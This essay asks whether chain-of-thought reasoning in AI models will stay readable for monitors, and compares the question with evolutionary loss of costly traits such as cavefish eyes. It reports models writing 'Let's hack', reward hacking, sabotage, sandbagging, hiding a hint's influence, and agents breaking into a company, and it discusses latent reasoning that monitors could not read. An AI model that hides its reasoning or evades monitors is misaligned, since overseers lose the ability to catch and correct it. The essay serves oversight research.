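# Would optimization pressure remove the readable step-by-step reasoning that AI oversight depends on?

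## What written reasoning is and why it might be lost

The strongest AI language models work through hard problems by writing out intermediate steps in text before they answer. Researchers call this text the model's chain of thought (CoT), or its written reasoning. Developers adopted the practice because it produced better answers, but it also helps with oversight. Most of the text is ordinary language, so people and other AI systems can read it and catch a model that is cheating on its task or working toward something nobody asked for. Overseers of current systems rely heavily on this. But writing out the steps takes time and computing power, and researchers disagree about whether the practice will survive as developers look for more efficient models.

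### How a model uses its own text

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end.

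A forward pass is one run of the network. First, each token becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors for that token and the tokens before it. The top layer's vector for the last token yields the probabilities for the next token. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, the stack has 12 to 96 layers or more, according to an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post from the research group Aether, calculates that a forward pass of Qwen3-235B, an open model with 94 layers, contains 470 sequential steps, because five operations in each layer have to happen one after another.

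Those 470 steps are fixed, however hard the question is. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that even the best models cannot solve a complex problem in one go. They get round this limit by writing. One of the textbook's sample problems asks how much food Herman needs to feed the birds half a cup every morning and half a cup every afternoon through December, January and February. A model that writes "31 + 31 + 28 = 90 days" adds the 90 to its own input, so later passes can start from it and use their steps for the next part of the problem.

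### Why long reasoning has to pass through the text

Inside a standard transformer, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Layer 61 can use what layer 60 computed for any earlier token, but layer 5 cannot. So if an intermediate result first appears at layer 60 of a 94-layer model, only the remaining 34 layers can build on it, however many tokens follow. Information can get from the top layer back to the bottom only through the text. The top layer determines a token, the software appends it to the text, and the bottom layer takes it in on the next pass.

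Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, built their case on this fact. Any sufficiently long chain of serial steps has to go through the chain of thought at some point. The arithmetic shows how much hangs on it. If a pass has *L* sequential steps and the model writes *T* tokens, the longest possible chain grows from *L* to roughly *L* × *T*. For the 94-layer model, a thousand tokens of writing raise the ceiling from 470 steps to 470,000. (The longest chain a system can run without passing through readable text is its opaque serial depth.)

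None of this guarantees that anyone can understand the text. A model could in principle use English words as a private code, but Korbak and colleagues argued that pretraining on human writing leaves models with a strong tendency to use words the way people do. They combined the two points in the externalized reasoning property, which holds that for hard enough tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that by default humans can understand it. The first half follows from the architecture, but the second is an observation about models as developers currently train them, and it could stop being true even if the architecture stayed the same.

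They also distinguished the *necessity* of reasoning in writing from the *propensity* to do it. When a task is too long for a single pass, the model has to write out some of its reasoning. It often does so on easier tasks too, which can help a monitor but isn't reliable. As models become able to do more in a single pass, fewer tasks require written reasoning, and monitoring the rest depends on the models' propensity to write it anyway.

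### Monitors, and why the text is so frank

A CoT monitor is an automated system, often another language model, that reads a model's reasoning along with other relevant information and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the response, substitute a safer action or send the case to a person. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) listed what to look for: exploiting flaws in a task's specification, inserting bugs on purpose, obeying malicious instructions planted in a web page, and deliberately underperforming on a test. Models are often very open about such behavior. Korbak and colleagues collected lines such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" from earlier experiments. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes reading the reasoning as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. Davies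 and Bearman (2026) recount in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI said its CoT monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

A model may write down that it is about to cheat, largely because of how developers train reasoning models. After pretraining a model to predict text, they usually train it on human or AI judgements of which of two responses is better, which teaches it to make its responses look good. They then use outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards the final result without grading the reasoning that led to it. For example, the model gets a maths problem with a known solution, writes reasoning of any length, and receives a reward if its answer is right.

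When graders score only the answer, training shapes the reasoning text only through its contribution to that answer, so the reasoning can contain things that graders would punish in the answer, including an intention to misbehave. Korbak and colleagues compared such text to activations, the numbers inside the network. Before reasoning models, people got chains of thought by asking a model to think step by step, and that text was under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of the model's output.

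Because nobody grades the reasoning, the model isn't penalised for admitting something there, but it isn't rewarded for clarity either, so readability depends on habits left over from pretraining. This is largely why Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity for oversight "fragile", and they described several ways to lose it. Much more outcome-based training could weaken the habit of writing in plain English. Developers could apply direct pressure by rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself, for instance to make it shorter or less offensive. Indirect pressure could come from rewards on something else, such as the answer. The same weights (the network's adjustable numbers) produce both reasoning and answer, so training the answer to please may change the reasoning too. New architectures could also make written reasoning unnecessary.

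In the 2025 talk, Korbak attributed readable reasoning to luck, since a decade earlier researchers had expected agents to emerge from networks that reasoned in opaque vectors. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) also credits "good fortune rather than inevitability", and adds that readability could be lost by accident if the reasoning leaks into the grading. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers, all else equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice".

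*Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 OpenAI paper, makes a reasonable case that rewarding each step instead makes reasoning more interpretable, because it pushes the model to follow a process that humans endorse. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak and colleagues wrote that it was plausible, though far from clear, that some supervision of the reasoning could improve safety more than the loss of monitorability would reduce it.

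### Legible, faithful, monitorable

Suppose a tester gives a model a multiple-choice question with a hint that the answer is C. The model answers A without the hint and C with it. When given the hint, it reasons through the options in clear English, finds a fault with A and settles on C, but never mentions the hint.

That text is legible, meaning a human or AI reader can understand it as ordinary language. It is not faithful, because it leaves out what changed the answer. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as cheating, from what the observer is allowed to see. Whether the text is monitorable therefore depends on what the observer wants to know. An observer who wants to know whether the model relied on a hint learns nothing from it, but one checking whether the model plans to delete a file might find it adequate.

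Reasoning can also be unfaithful but still monitorable. A model might misdescribe how it did a piece of arithmetic but also write that it is going to copy the result from a file it has no permission to open, and the monitor would catch that. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) requires only that a monitor can detect the property in question, even if the text doesn't reflect the causes of the decision. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) similarly requires only that, whenever a harmful action requires reasoning, the incriminating part of that reasoning appears in a form the monitor can read.

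Korbak thinks people overstate what the many demonstrations of unfaithful reasoning show, because researchers tend to test on questions easy enough for the model to answer without writing anything, so the text can be purely for show. The hint example has this weakness, which makes it good evidence about easy questions but rather poor evidence about a plan that takes thousands of steps.

### The loss argument

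The case for expecting readable reasoning to disappear has four premises. Call it the loss argument.

1. Written reasoning is costly.
2. Something cheaper and unreadable can do its work.
3. The optimizing process can reach that substitute.
4. Nothing in the process rewards legibility enough to offset the cost.

The claim that written reasoning is inefficient is the least controversial. Each token needs its own forward pass, and the passes must run one after another. Text also carries much less information than the network's internal vectors. *13 Arguments* cites an estimate from the forecasting scenario *AI 2027* that a token chosen from a vocabulary of about 100,000 carries roughly as much information as a single number inside the network (about 17 bits), while the vector behind it holds thousands of such numbers. But this limit may also have benefits that offset some of the inefficiency,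 since discrete words are arguably more reliable than continuous vectors and easier to correct when something goes wrong.

The obvious substitute for written reasoning is latent reasoning, which is multi-step reasoning carried out in the model's internal vectors instead of in text. *13 Arguments* argues that a model with no limit on its internal computation could do everything a model with written reasoning can, and could skip the writing whenever that is more efficient. That is probably right, but it leaves open whether anyone can build such a model at a reasonable price. The same post noted that years of effort had not produced one that worked at scale. By late 2026 the situation had changed somewhat. Davies and Bearman knew of no leading model confirmed to reason this way, but they cited press reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, a design that runs the same block of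 layers several times before producing a token.

Models may not reach a better way of reasoning even if one exists. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calls natural-language reasoning a strong local optimum, meaning that every small change makes things worse even though a larger change might improve them. Pretraining brings models to this optimum, and moving them away from it would probably take a great deal of optimization pressure. Training efficiency also favors natural-language reasoning. A standard transformer learns from all the tokens of a document at once, because the document already contains every next token. A model that feeds its internal vectors forward from one token to the next must process the tokens in order, so it can be more efficient to run but much less efficient to train.

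The premise about reward depends as much on developers' choices as on the models. Readable reasoning helps customers and developers find out why a model went wrong, and it helps companies detect misuse. Researchers use the term "monitorability tax" for the performance or money a developer gives up to keep reasoning readable. *13 Arguments* expresses doubt that companies would accept this tax for long if latent models turned out much more capable. But developers can deliberately reward informative text, and Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that does this without using a monitor as the grader. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, and monitorability improved in all three. The premise may therefore hold today and fail later if a developer decides to accept the tax.

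The conclusion follows only if all four premises hold at once for the same optimizing process. If one fails, readable reasoning could still disappear for an unrelated reason.

### Four ways to lose it

People who speak of "losing" the chain of thought can mean quite different things:

- The reasoning moves into latent form, which commentators also call "neuralese". In *AI 2027*, as *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* summarises it, models pass a full vector back to their first layer in place of a single token.
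- The text shrinks. Nicholas Andresen describes an experiment in which, on tasks that allowed it, the reasoning got shorter over the course of training and monitorability dropped.
- The language drifts. OpenAI recently published excerpts from the reasoning of misbehaving agents with "plain-language interpretations" alongside, which Davies and Bearman take as a sign that readers could not follow the originals.
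- The text stays fluent but stops being informative, as when a model has already settled on an answer and then writes a plausible derivation of it.

The loss argument explains some of these much better than others. Latent reasoning and shrinkage both save tokens, and drift does too if the new dialect is terser. Fluent, uninformative text saves no tokens over honest text of the same length, so pressure to save tokens would not produce it by itself. Some other pressure must be involved, such as training that penalises reasoning for looking bad. Alternatively, the tokens may give the model computing time while the words describe something else, a possibility Davies and Bearman call scaffolding.

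The outcomes also differ in how easy they are to notice. Drift is visible in the text, and a word count reveals shrinkage. A move into latent form may be harder to spot than it sounds, since a model could keep writing while doing more and more of its reasoning outside the text. Fluent text that no longer informs readers about the model's reasoning looks the same as text that does, and only an experiment can distinguish them.

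### Who or what is optimizing

The training algorithm is one optimizer. It adjusts the network's weights in small steps toward higher reward, so it doesn't make changes that would lower reward now but raise it later. In a standard transformer, it can fit more of the reasoning into each forward pass, shorten the text, or let the language drift. But it can't change the architecture, so adding a new path from the top layers back to the bottom ones would require someone to redesign the network.

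Developers can spend a year on a design that performs worse at first, so they can escape local optima that trap the training algorithm. Competition gives them a reason to move reasoning out of the text, since Hashim points out that a model that does more of its reasoning internally could deliver the same performance with a smaller, cheaper system. Yet developers can also value legibility for its own sake, whereas the algorithm responds only to what someone has put into the reward. Developers' difficulty is partly that they need to coordinate. Davies and Bearman suggest that most leading companies consider monitorability important, but that each may hesitate to pay for it without some assurance that its rivals will too.

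AI systems that redesign AI would be another source of optimization pressure. They could try many more architectures than a human team, including strange ones, and might find substitutes for written reasoning that neither the training algorithm nor a company's engineers would find. What they kept would depend heavily on their instructions, and an objective made up of benchmark scores and running costs includes nothing to protect reasoning in English. Such systems might still find it useful. A reader of *13 Arguments* replied that a model can review legible reasoning, find the root of a mistake and learn from the corrected version, and that it is unclear whether a model could do the same with its own vectors.

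## How evolution loses costly traits

Biologists have long studied what happens to a trait that uses a lot of resources once its benefits no longer outweigh that use, a question much like the one the loss argument raises. Fish that colonise dark caves often lose their eyes, and birds on islands without predators often lose the ability to fly. Darwin expected natural selection to shrink useless organs because this would save resources, but he made an exception for the eyes of cave animals. He attributed their loss "wholly to disuse" because he found it hard to imagine how a useless eye could harm its owner.

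### Three routes to loss

*Relaxed selection in the wild* (Lahti, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) defines relaxed selection as a change in the environment that weakens or removes a source of selection that used to maintain a trait. Darkness relaxes selection for eyesight, for example, and cleaning up a pollutant relaxes selection for resistance to it. Everything else that acts on the trait stays the same, so biologists can't predict from relaxed selection alone whether the trait will shrink, or how fast. There are three main possible outcomes.

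One way evolution removes a costly trait is through natural selection favouring animals that have less of it. An animal that builds less of a useless organ can use the energy for growth or offspring. Some drawbacks apply wherever the animal lives. One mutation protects *Culex* mosquitoes from insecticide by altering an enzyme, but the altered enzyme works less well in the nervous system, and without insecticide the resistant insects often do worse than ordinary ones. Other drawbacks depend on the environment. Developing armour plates slows sticklebacks' growth in fresh water but not in salt water.

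A trait can also decay when it is useless but harmless. Normally, a mutation that damages a fish's eyes disappears because its carriers do badly. In the dark, the carriers do as well as other fish, so such mutations accumulate, and some spread through the whole population by chance (genetic drift). This tends to be slow. Lahti and colleagues cite a field study of trembling aspen, a tree that can spread for a very long time by sprouting clones. Older clones produced less viable pollen, and sexual fitness declined by 0.01% to 0.1% per year.

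Finally, a trait can be lost as a side effect of selection on another trait. Many genes influence several traits, which biologists call pleiotropy. A variant that improves an animal's sense of taste may spread even if it also damages the eyes.

*The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* predicts that a useless trait will disappear much faster if it is also harmful, a situation it calls reversed selection. In arthropods that now reproduce asexually, female sexual traits seem to have shrunk more than male ones, probably because the traits put females at a disadvantage, while males are so rare that selection hardly acts on theirs.

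Until the 1990s most biologists assumed that useless traits were neutral and decayed gradually. Lahti and colleagues report that most studies that specifically looked for a role for selection found one. (Researchers may look hardest where they already suspect a cost, so the true share could be lower.)

### How fast a cheaper variant spreads

Suppose a gene has two variants, and the one that builds an eye that uses less energy leaves 1 + *s* copies in the next generation for every copy the other leaves. The odds of drawing the energy-saving variant from the population then multiply by 1 + *s* each generation, so the logarithm of the odds rises by ln(1 + *s*), which is very close to *s* when *s* is small.

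When a variant rises from 1% to 99% of the population, its odds go from 1 to 99 to 99 to 1, which multiplies them by 99 × 99 = 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.19, so the takeover lasts about 9.2/*s* generations. That is 919 generations with a 1% advantage (*s* = 0.01) and about 9,200 with a 0.1% advantage. The variant spends more than half of that time either below 10% or above 90%, when an observer would notice little change.

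This calculation ignores luck, which matters in small populations. Geneticists measure luck with the effective population size, *N*, the size of an idealised population that would fluctuate as much as the real one. When *s* is well below roughly 1/*N*, chance outweighs selection. A standard formula, due to Motoo Kimura, gives the probability that a single new copy eventually takes over:

(1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−4*Ns*))

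For a mutation with no effect on survival or reproduction, the probability is 1/(2*N*).

Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023), in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, put the effective population of Pachón Cave in Mexico at around 200 fish, or perhaps more. That places the dividing line near *s* = 0.005. They also cite an estimate that variants causing blindness needed an advantage of about 0.01 to take over. At that strength, a new copy has a 2% chance of taking over, eight times the 0.25% chance of a neutral mutation. With an advantage of only 0.0001, the chance is 0.26%, barely above the neutral chance. But in a population of 100,000, the same advantage would make the variant 40 times as likely as a neutral mutation to take over.

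Even in the favourable case, 98% of new copies die out while they are still rare. The 919 generations start only after a copy survives that stage.

Drift can do the job too, given time. Lanfear (2014) explains that neutral changes accumulate at the mutation rate whatever the population size. A bigger population produces more mutations, but each has a proportionally smaller chance of taking over, and the two effects cancel. If disabling mutations hit a gene at a rate of 0.00001 per generation, a small population has about a 63% chance of having lost it after 100,000 generations. (Culver and colleagues attach the 63% to 50,000 years at five years per generation. That is only 10,000 generations, for which their formula gives about 9%.)

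The most thorough estimate they cite is that the cave and surface fish split 161,000 to 191,000 generations ago, which would put the chance at 80% to 85%. That would be enough time for either selection or drift to remove the eyes. Another study suggests a split as recent as 20,000 years ago, which would make drift much less likely.

### What happened to the cavefish's eyes

The Mexican tetra, *Astyanax mexicanus*, has good eyes in rivers, but several cave populations are pale and blind. The two forms can still interbreed, so geneticists can study what changed in more detail than in almost any other cave animal.

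In *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish* (2015), Moran, Softley and Warrant measured how much energy vision uses. They calculated how much oxygen the eyes and the visual parts of the brain consume, according to National Geographic's *How This Cave-Dwelling Fish Lost Its Eyes to Evolution* (2015). Vision took 15% of resting metabolism in a one-gram fish and 5% in an 8.5-gram fish, whose eyes and brain are smaller relative to its body.

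Cavefish still do much of the work of building eyes, so the energy they save by losing them must come from upkeep. Their embryos start making eyes, but the lens cells begin to die about 24 hours into development, according to Knowable Magazine's *How the cavefish lost its eyes*. Maintaining an eye takes a lot of energy, and it takes the most in the dark, where the eye is least useful. The vertebrate retina uses about 50% more oxygen in the dark than in the light.

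So a sighted fish in a cave uses a substantial amount of energy on its eyes. But a 15% saving in resting metabolism doesn't necessarily mean 15% more offspring, and nobody can calculate the advantage without knowing how hungry the fish were. Charles Breder, who spent years studying these caves, doubted that food was short in them, although darkness makes any food harder to find. A Brazilian cave fish, *Eigenmannia*, further complicates the energy explanation. It has lost its eyes but still generates an electric field, which can use up to a quarter of its energy budget. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* infers that the fish has enough food and probably lost its eyes through neutral decay.

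In *Regressive Evolution in the Mexican Cave Tetra, Astyanax mexicanus*, Protas, Conrad and colleagues (2007) looked for traces of selection in the genes instead. They crossed Pachón cavefish with surface fish, bred the hybrids with each other and examined 539 of their offspring. Each carried a different mixture of cave and surface DNA, so the researchers could find stretches where fish with the cave version tended to have smaller eyes or fewer pigment cells.

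Protas and colleagues found 12 regions of the genome that affected the size of the eye or lens, and the cavefish version reduced it at all 12. They argued that drift should have fixed some eye-enlarging variants by chance, so the uniform pattern pointed to selection against eyes. Of 13 regions that affected the number of pigment cells, the cavefish version reduced it at eight and increased it at five. They attributed this mixed pattern to drift or to side effects of selection on other traits.

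Random mutations in eye genes are not equally likely to go in either direction, so 12 out of 12 is not comparable to twelve coin tosses that all came up heads.

Most mutations that affect eyes do damage, so drift would also tend to produce smaller eyes. Culver and colleagues make this objection, and it seems right. The contrast with pigment is only a partial reply to it, because the mutations that affect pigment may be more varied.

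Pigment loss is also a poor example of neutral decay. *A pleiotropic interaction between vision loss and hypermelanism in Astyanax mexicanus* found that losing sight can darken a fish, because the pituitary gland then keeps releasing a hormone that stimulates pigment. Some of the cave variants that seem to add pigment could therefore do so by damaging the eyes. Selection may also have favoured the loss of pigment. Surface fish engineered to carry mutations in *oca2*, the gene behind albinism in several caves, slept less than their siblings, and the gene shows signs of positive selection in more than one cave population. Crosses like these can locate the relevant DNA and reveal the direction of its effect, but they can't establish why a variant spread.

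Yamamoto, Jeffery and colleagues tested the side-effect explanation in 2009 by intervening in development. The gene *sonic hedgehog*, which helps lay out the head, is active over a wider area in cavefish embryos. Culver and colleagues recount that changing the strength of this signal in embryos altered the eyes, the size of the jaw and the number of taste buds. The researchers also gave surface fish a heat-responsive version of the gene, and the fish developed degenerate eyes or extra taste buds depending on the temperature.

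This experiment is much better evidence of cause than a correlation, and it shows that one signal can shrink eyes and improve feeding equipment. It is less clear whether the natural difference in that signal between cave and surface fish is large enough to do both. The experiment also doesn't show that selection favoured better feeding, and the crosses suggest that better feeding can't be the whole explanation. Six of the 12 eye and lens regions overlapped with regions for jaws, teeth or taste buds, but the other six accounted for more of the variation in eye size. None of the 12 was close enough to *sonic hedgehog* for a mutation in the gene itself to be a likely cause.

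Borowsky (2013), in *Eye regression in blind Astyanax cavefish*, adds that overlapping regions don't prove that a single gene has both effects, because each region contains many genes. Espinasa, Bibliowicz and colleagues (2014), in *Enhanced prey capture skills in Astyanax cavefish larvae*, tested for a feeding advantage and found that hybrid young with smaller eyes were no better at catching prey in the dark. They tested only fish in their first month, so a benefit could still appear later. Borowsky thinks direct selection, drift and side effects probably all contributed, which fits the evidence better than any one of them alone.

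### Flight on islands

Birds have lost flight on islands more than a thousand times, according to *Predictable evolution toward flightlessness in volant island birds* (Wright, Steadman and Witt, 2016). The paper examines whether island birds that can still fly are also evolving toward flightlessness. Flight muscles use a lot of energy, and a bird that rarely has to escape a predator may do well with smaller ones.

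They first weighed the flight muscles of more than 8,000 birds from 868 species and found that species confined to islands had smaller muscles for their body mass than their continental relatives. They then measured museum skeletons from 366 populations on 80 islands in the Pacific and Caribbean, using the keel of the breastbone as a guide to muscle size. Birds had smaller keels and longer legs on islands with fewer kinds of birds of prey and no native predatory mammals. These two predator factors explained about half of the variation in the balance between wings and legs, while island area alone explained 28%.

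The longer legs are the most informative detail because harmless mutations might wear down an unused muscle, but they wouldn't be expected to lengthen the legs in the same populations, across nine families of birds. Selection that shifts resources from wings to legs would explain both changes. Wright and colleagues considered whether island birds have longer legs because they use a wider range of perches, but island hummingbirds and kingfishers also have longer legs, and they rarely hop or cling.

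The study still only compared places, without adding or removing predators. Islands with few birds of prey also have few other land birds (the two counts are almost perfectly correlated), so competition or food could account for part of the pattern. Body proportions can also mislead. *A transition toward flightlessness in Mallards, Indian Runner Ducks* (Heers, Coultley and Gregorio, 2026) found that ducks' wings may at first be small relative to their bodies because of a larger body rather than reduced wings.

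### Spores in the laboratory

Biologists can watch bacteria lose a trait as it happens. When food runs out, *Bacillus subtilis* can turn itself into a spore, a dormant cell that survives heat, radiation and starvation. Karakoç, Shoemaker and Lennon (2026) calculate in *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation* that making and reviving a spore takes nearly 10 billion molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, or roughly 10% of the cell's total energy budget. Forming the spore takes eight to ten hours, long enough for a growing cell to divide many times.

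Spores are useless in a laboratory flask with plenty of food, so selection for making them relaxes. Maughan and colleagues (2007), in *The Roles of Mutation Accumulation and Selection in Loss of Sporulation*, used simulations and statistical regression to separate the possible causes of that loss in five laboratory-evolved populations. Mutation accumulation alone was enough to explain the loss in four populations, and they found evidence that selection had contributed in the fifth.

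Although sporulation takes a lot of energy, a cell spends most of it only when it makes a spore. A well-fed cell mainly has to copy the genes involved, which by the figures of Karakoç and colleagues takes less than 1% of the energy of the full spore cycle. Sporulation also depends on many genes, so many different mutations can break it. Karakoç and colleagues cite models predicting that mutation accumulation alone would lead to its loss within about 100 million generations, or around 13,000 years of uninterrupted growth at the rate they use, 1.16 hours per generation.

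Finding that mutation is *enough* to explain a loss doesn't rule out some selection, particularly if its effect was weak. Karakoç and colleagues compared genomes and concluded that, alongside neutral decay, selection can favour mutations that disable sporulation because making spores uses energy. Loss also isn't inevitable over the length of an experiment. In *Rampant loss of social traits during domestication*, another population of the same species evolved in rich food and kept its ability to make spores.

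### Dollo's law

In the 1890s the Belgian palaeontologist Louis Dollo proposed that a lineage never returns to exactly the state its ancestors left. Biologists now treat Dollo's law as a statement about probability. A complex trait needs many working genes, and each can break independently once selection no longer maintains them. Suppose a trait needs 20 genes, each with the mutation rate used above for the cavefish. After 10,000 generations any one gene has about a 90% chance of still working, but the chance that all 20 still work is about 14%. After 100,000 generations that chance is about two in a billion. Reversal is unlikely because almost any mutation can do the damage, while repairing it would take specific mutations in many genes.

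The argument applies to a trait's genes, which can survive after the trait itself disappears. Moose that grow up without predators are less vigilant, but Lahti and colleagues report that mothers quickly become watchful again after returning wolves kill their calves. The moose's genes haven't changed, so nothing needs repair. Cavefish have changed genetically, but much of their machinery for building eyes still works. In an experiment published in 2000, researchers transplanted a lens from a surface fish embryo into a cavefish embryo, and the cavefish's eye grew a retina and other important parts. Blind fish from different caves can also produce sighted young when crossed, because each parent supplies working versions of genes that are broken in the other.

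After a trait is lost, its genes are more likely to survive if the organism also uses them for something else. *Molecular evolution of anthocyanin pigmentation genes following losses of flower color* examined plants whose flowers had lost their pigment. In two of the pigment genes, mutations that alter the protein had accumulated about twice as fast, relative to silent mutations, as in plants with coloured flowers. They had still accumulated more slowly than they would in a gene with no function, so selection was still protecting the two genes.

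Some lineages seem to have regained a trait long after losing it. In 2003 Whiting, Bradler and Maxwell concluded from a family tree of stick insects that winged species had descended from wingless ancestors. Others dispute this because the result depends on how much harder one assumes it is to gain wings than to lose them. No flightless bird lineage is known to have regained flight, and Wright and colleagues describe the loss as irreversible.

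Marshall, Raff and Raff estimated in 1994 that a silenced gene has a reasonable chance of being reactivated for up to about six million years, but essentially none after ten million unless another function preserves it. The South American frog *Gastrotheca guentheri* regained teeth in its lower jaw after its ancestors had apparently lacked them for more than 200 million years. Most frogs kept their upper teeth, so the genes for making teeth had stayed in use.

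## Why some costly traits last, and how far the comparison with AI holds

Many costly traits last for millions of years. Some bring back the resources they use, and others share mechanisms with something the organism can't do without. Sometimes a design that uses fewer resources exists, but evolution has no workable way to reach it. A costly trait can also last because of how other animals respond to it, which is the closest match to an AI model whose reasoning people read.

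### Brains that pay for themselves

Brains use a lot of energy, so biologists expect large ones to last only if they help the animal enough to make up for it. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of large brains in guppies. In each of three breeding stocks descended from wild fish caught in Trinidad, they bred one line for large brains relative to body length and another for small ones. By the fifth generation, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 15.4% in relative brain size and 11.9% in the number of neurons, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* (2020).

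Females from the large-brained lines did better in a learning task, but the large-brained lines also had smaller guts and fewer young. Later work found that large-brained females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the task showed better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues then reported in *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search* (2014) that large-brained males were also faster to learn the way through a maze to a female. But brain size made no difference to the learning strategies of 96 females in a test where the rewarded choice kept switching.

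The lines diverged within a few generations, so the wild fish must have carried enough genetic variation to evolve smaller brains. Wild guppies' brains probably stay their current size because they are worth the energy where guppies live. But the benefit depends on the task, and a guppy that never faced the harder tasks would be better off with a smaller brain.

### What snakes kept of their legs

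Snakes lost their legs about 150 million years ago, but their DNA still contains many of the switches that other animals use to build them. These switches, called enhancers, control when and where a gene turns on. Carlos Infante and colleagues found that around half of them were active in the developing genitals of mice as well as the limbs, National Geographic reports. When the researchers deleted one, called HLEB, from mouse embryos, the mice grew up with smaller hips and a smaller penis bone. The snake version of HLEB no longer works in hindlimbs but still works in genitals, which would explain why selection has preserved it.

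A short stretch of DNA takes very little energy to copy, so this case is better evidence about entanglement than about traits that take a lot of energy to maintain. It is also a warning about relying on entanglement, because snakes kept the switch but lost their legs. Selection preserved only the functions of the switch that snakes still needed. *Phenotype loss is associated with widespread divergence of the gene regulatory landscape* found that other switches that had changed unusually fast in snakes tended to lie near genes involved in limb development, including *Tbx4*, the gene that HLEB controls.

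### Why no mammal does without males

In most animals, half of a mother's offspring are sons, who bear no young. A female who could produce only daughters, without mating, would have twice as many daughters as her rivals. If all else were equal, the ratio of asexual to sexual females would double each generation. Asexual females would go from 1% to 99% of all females in about 13 generations, by the same arithmetic used for the cavefish. A variant with a 1% advantage would take 919. In *The two‐fold cost of sex*, Gibson, Delph and Lively (2017) put sexual and asexual snails together in large outdoor tanks, and the asexual ones increased about as fast as this calculation predicts.

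Some lizards and sharks reproduce without males. *Mysteries and unsolved problems of mammalian fertilization and related topics* gives the mourning gecko as an example, and adds that mammals can do it only after extensive manipulation of their eggs. The obstacle is genomic imprinting. Eggs and sperm carry different chemical marks on certain genes, so some work only when inherited from the mother and others only when inherited from the father. An embryo with two maternal sets of genes has no working copies of the genes that must come from the father, and it dies early in development.

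Wei, Yang and Zhao (2022), in *Viable offspring derived from single unfertilized mammalian oocytes*, rewrote these marks in unfertilised mouse eggs. They first changed the two regions that earlier work had identified as the main barrier, but none of the embryos developed to term. Then they changed seven regions at once and transferred 192 embryos into foster mothers. Three pups were born alive, and one grew up and had young of her own. The two that died had each lost the correct mark in at least one of the seven regions.

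In evolution, those changes would have to arise one or two at a time, without any step killing its carrier. The researchers could make all seven together because they knew which regions mattered. Imprinting can't be the only reason mammals have kept males, since most reptiles and fish reproduce sexually without any such barrier. Sex must have its own benefits, and genetic diversity that protects a species from disease may be one. But imprinting would explain why mammals have no equivalent of the mourning gecko.

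### What keeps a signal honest

A peacock's train is conspicuous and probably makes the bird easier to catch. Darwin attributed such ornaments to the taste of females, but he never explained why females should have that taste. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that the ornament is useful because it is a handicap. In his account, a male that survives with one has shown his quality. If the ornament had no effect on survival, males could easily fake it, and females would come to ignore it. Zahavi later argued that waste keeps signals reliable, and he extended the idea to all animal signals as the Handicap Principle.

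Many biologists doubted Zahavi's idea until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in which each male chooses how much to invest in his display. In the model, the same display reduces a poor-quality male's fitness more than a good one's. Better males therefore display more, and females who choose mates by their displays pick the better males. Grafen concluded that this vindicated Zahavi, and most of the field agreed.

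Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that it did nothing of the kind. Suppose a large display brings a male matings worth 10 units of fitness, and costs a healthy male 4 units and a sick male 12. The healthy male gains 6 by displaying, while the sick one would lose 2, so only healthy males display. If the display became free for healthy males, the sick ones would still lose 2 by copying it, and it would be just as reliable although no one who used it paid anything. But if it cost every male 4, the sick ones would display too and females would learn nothing from it. What keeps the signal honest in this example is that the benefit lies between the two costs:

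cost to a healthy male < benefit < cost to a sick male

The size of the honest male's cost doesn't matter, as long as it is less than the benefit. Grafen's model produced costly signals because it assumed that the worst male's signal cost nothing, which excluded the solutions in which better males signal at no cost. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) later proved for the general case, in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, that the cost to an honest signaller has no effect on whether honesty is stable. That cost can be zero or even negative, meaning that the signal benefits its sender whatever the receiver does.

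Receivers can also punish cheating. A weak animal that signals strength may end up fighting a strong one. *Dialogues in colour and behaviour* (2025) found that male lizards matched the vigour of an opponent's display and the brightness of the yellow on its back, so a male that exaggerated would presumably provoke a stronger response.

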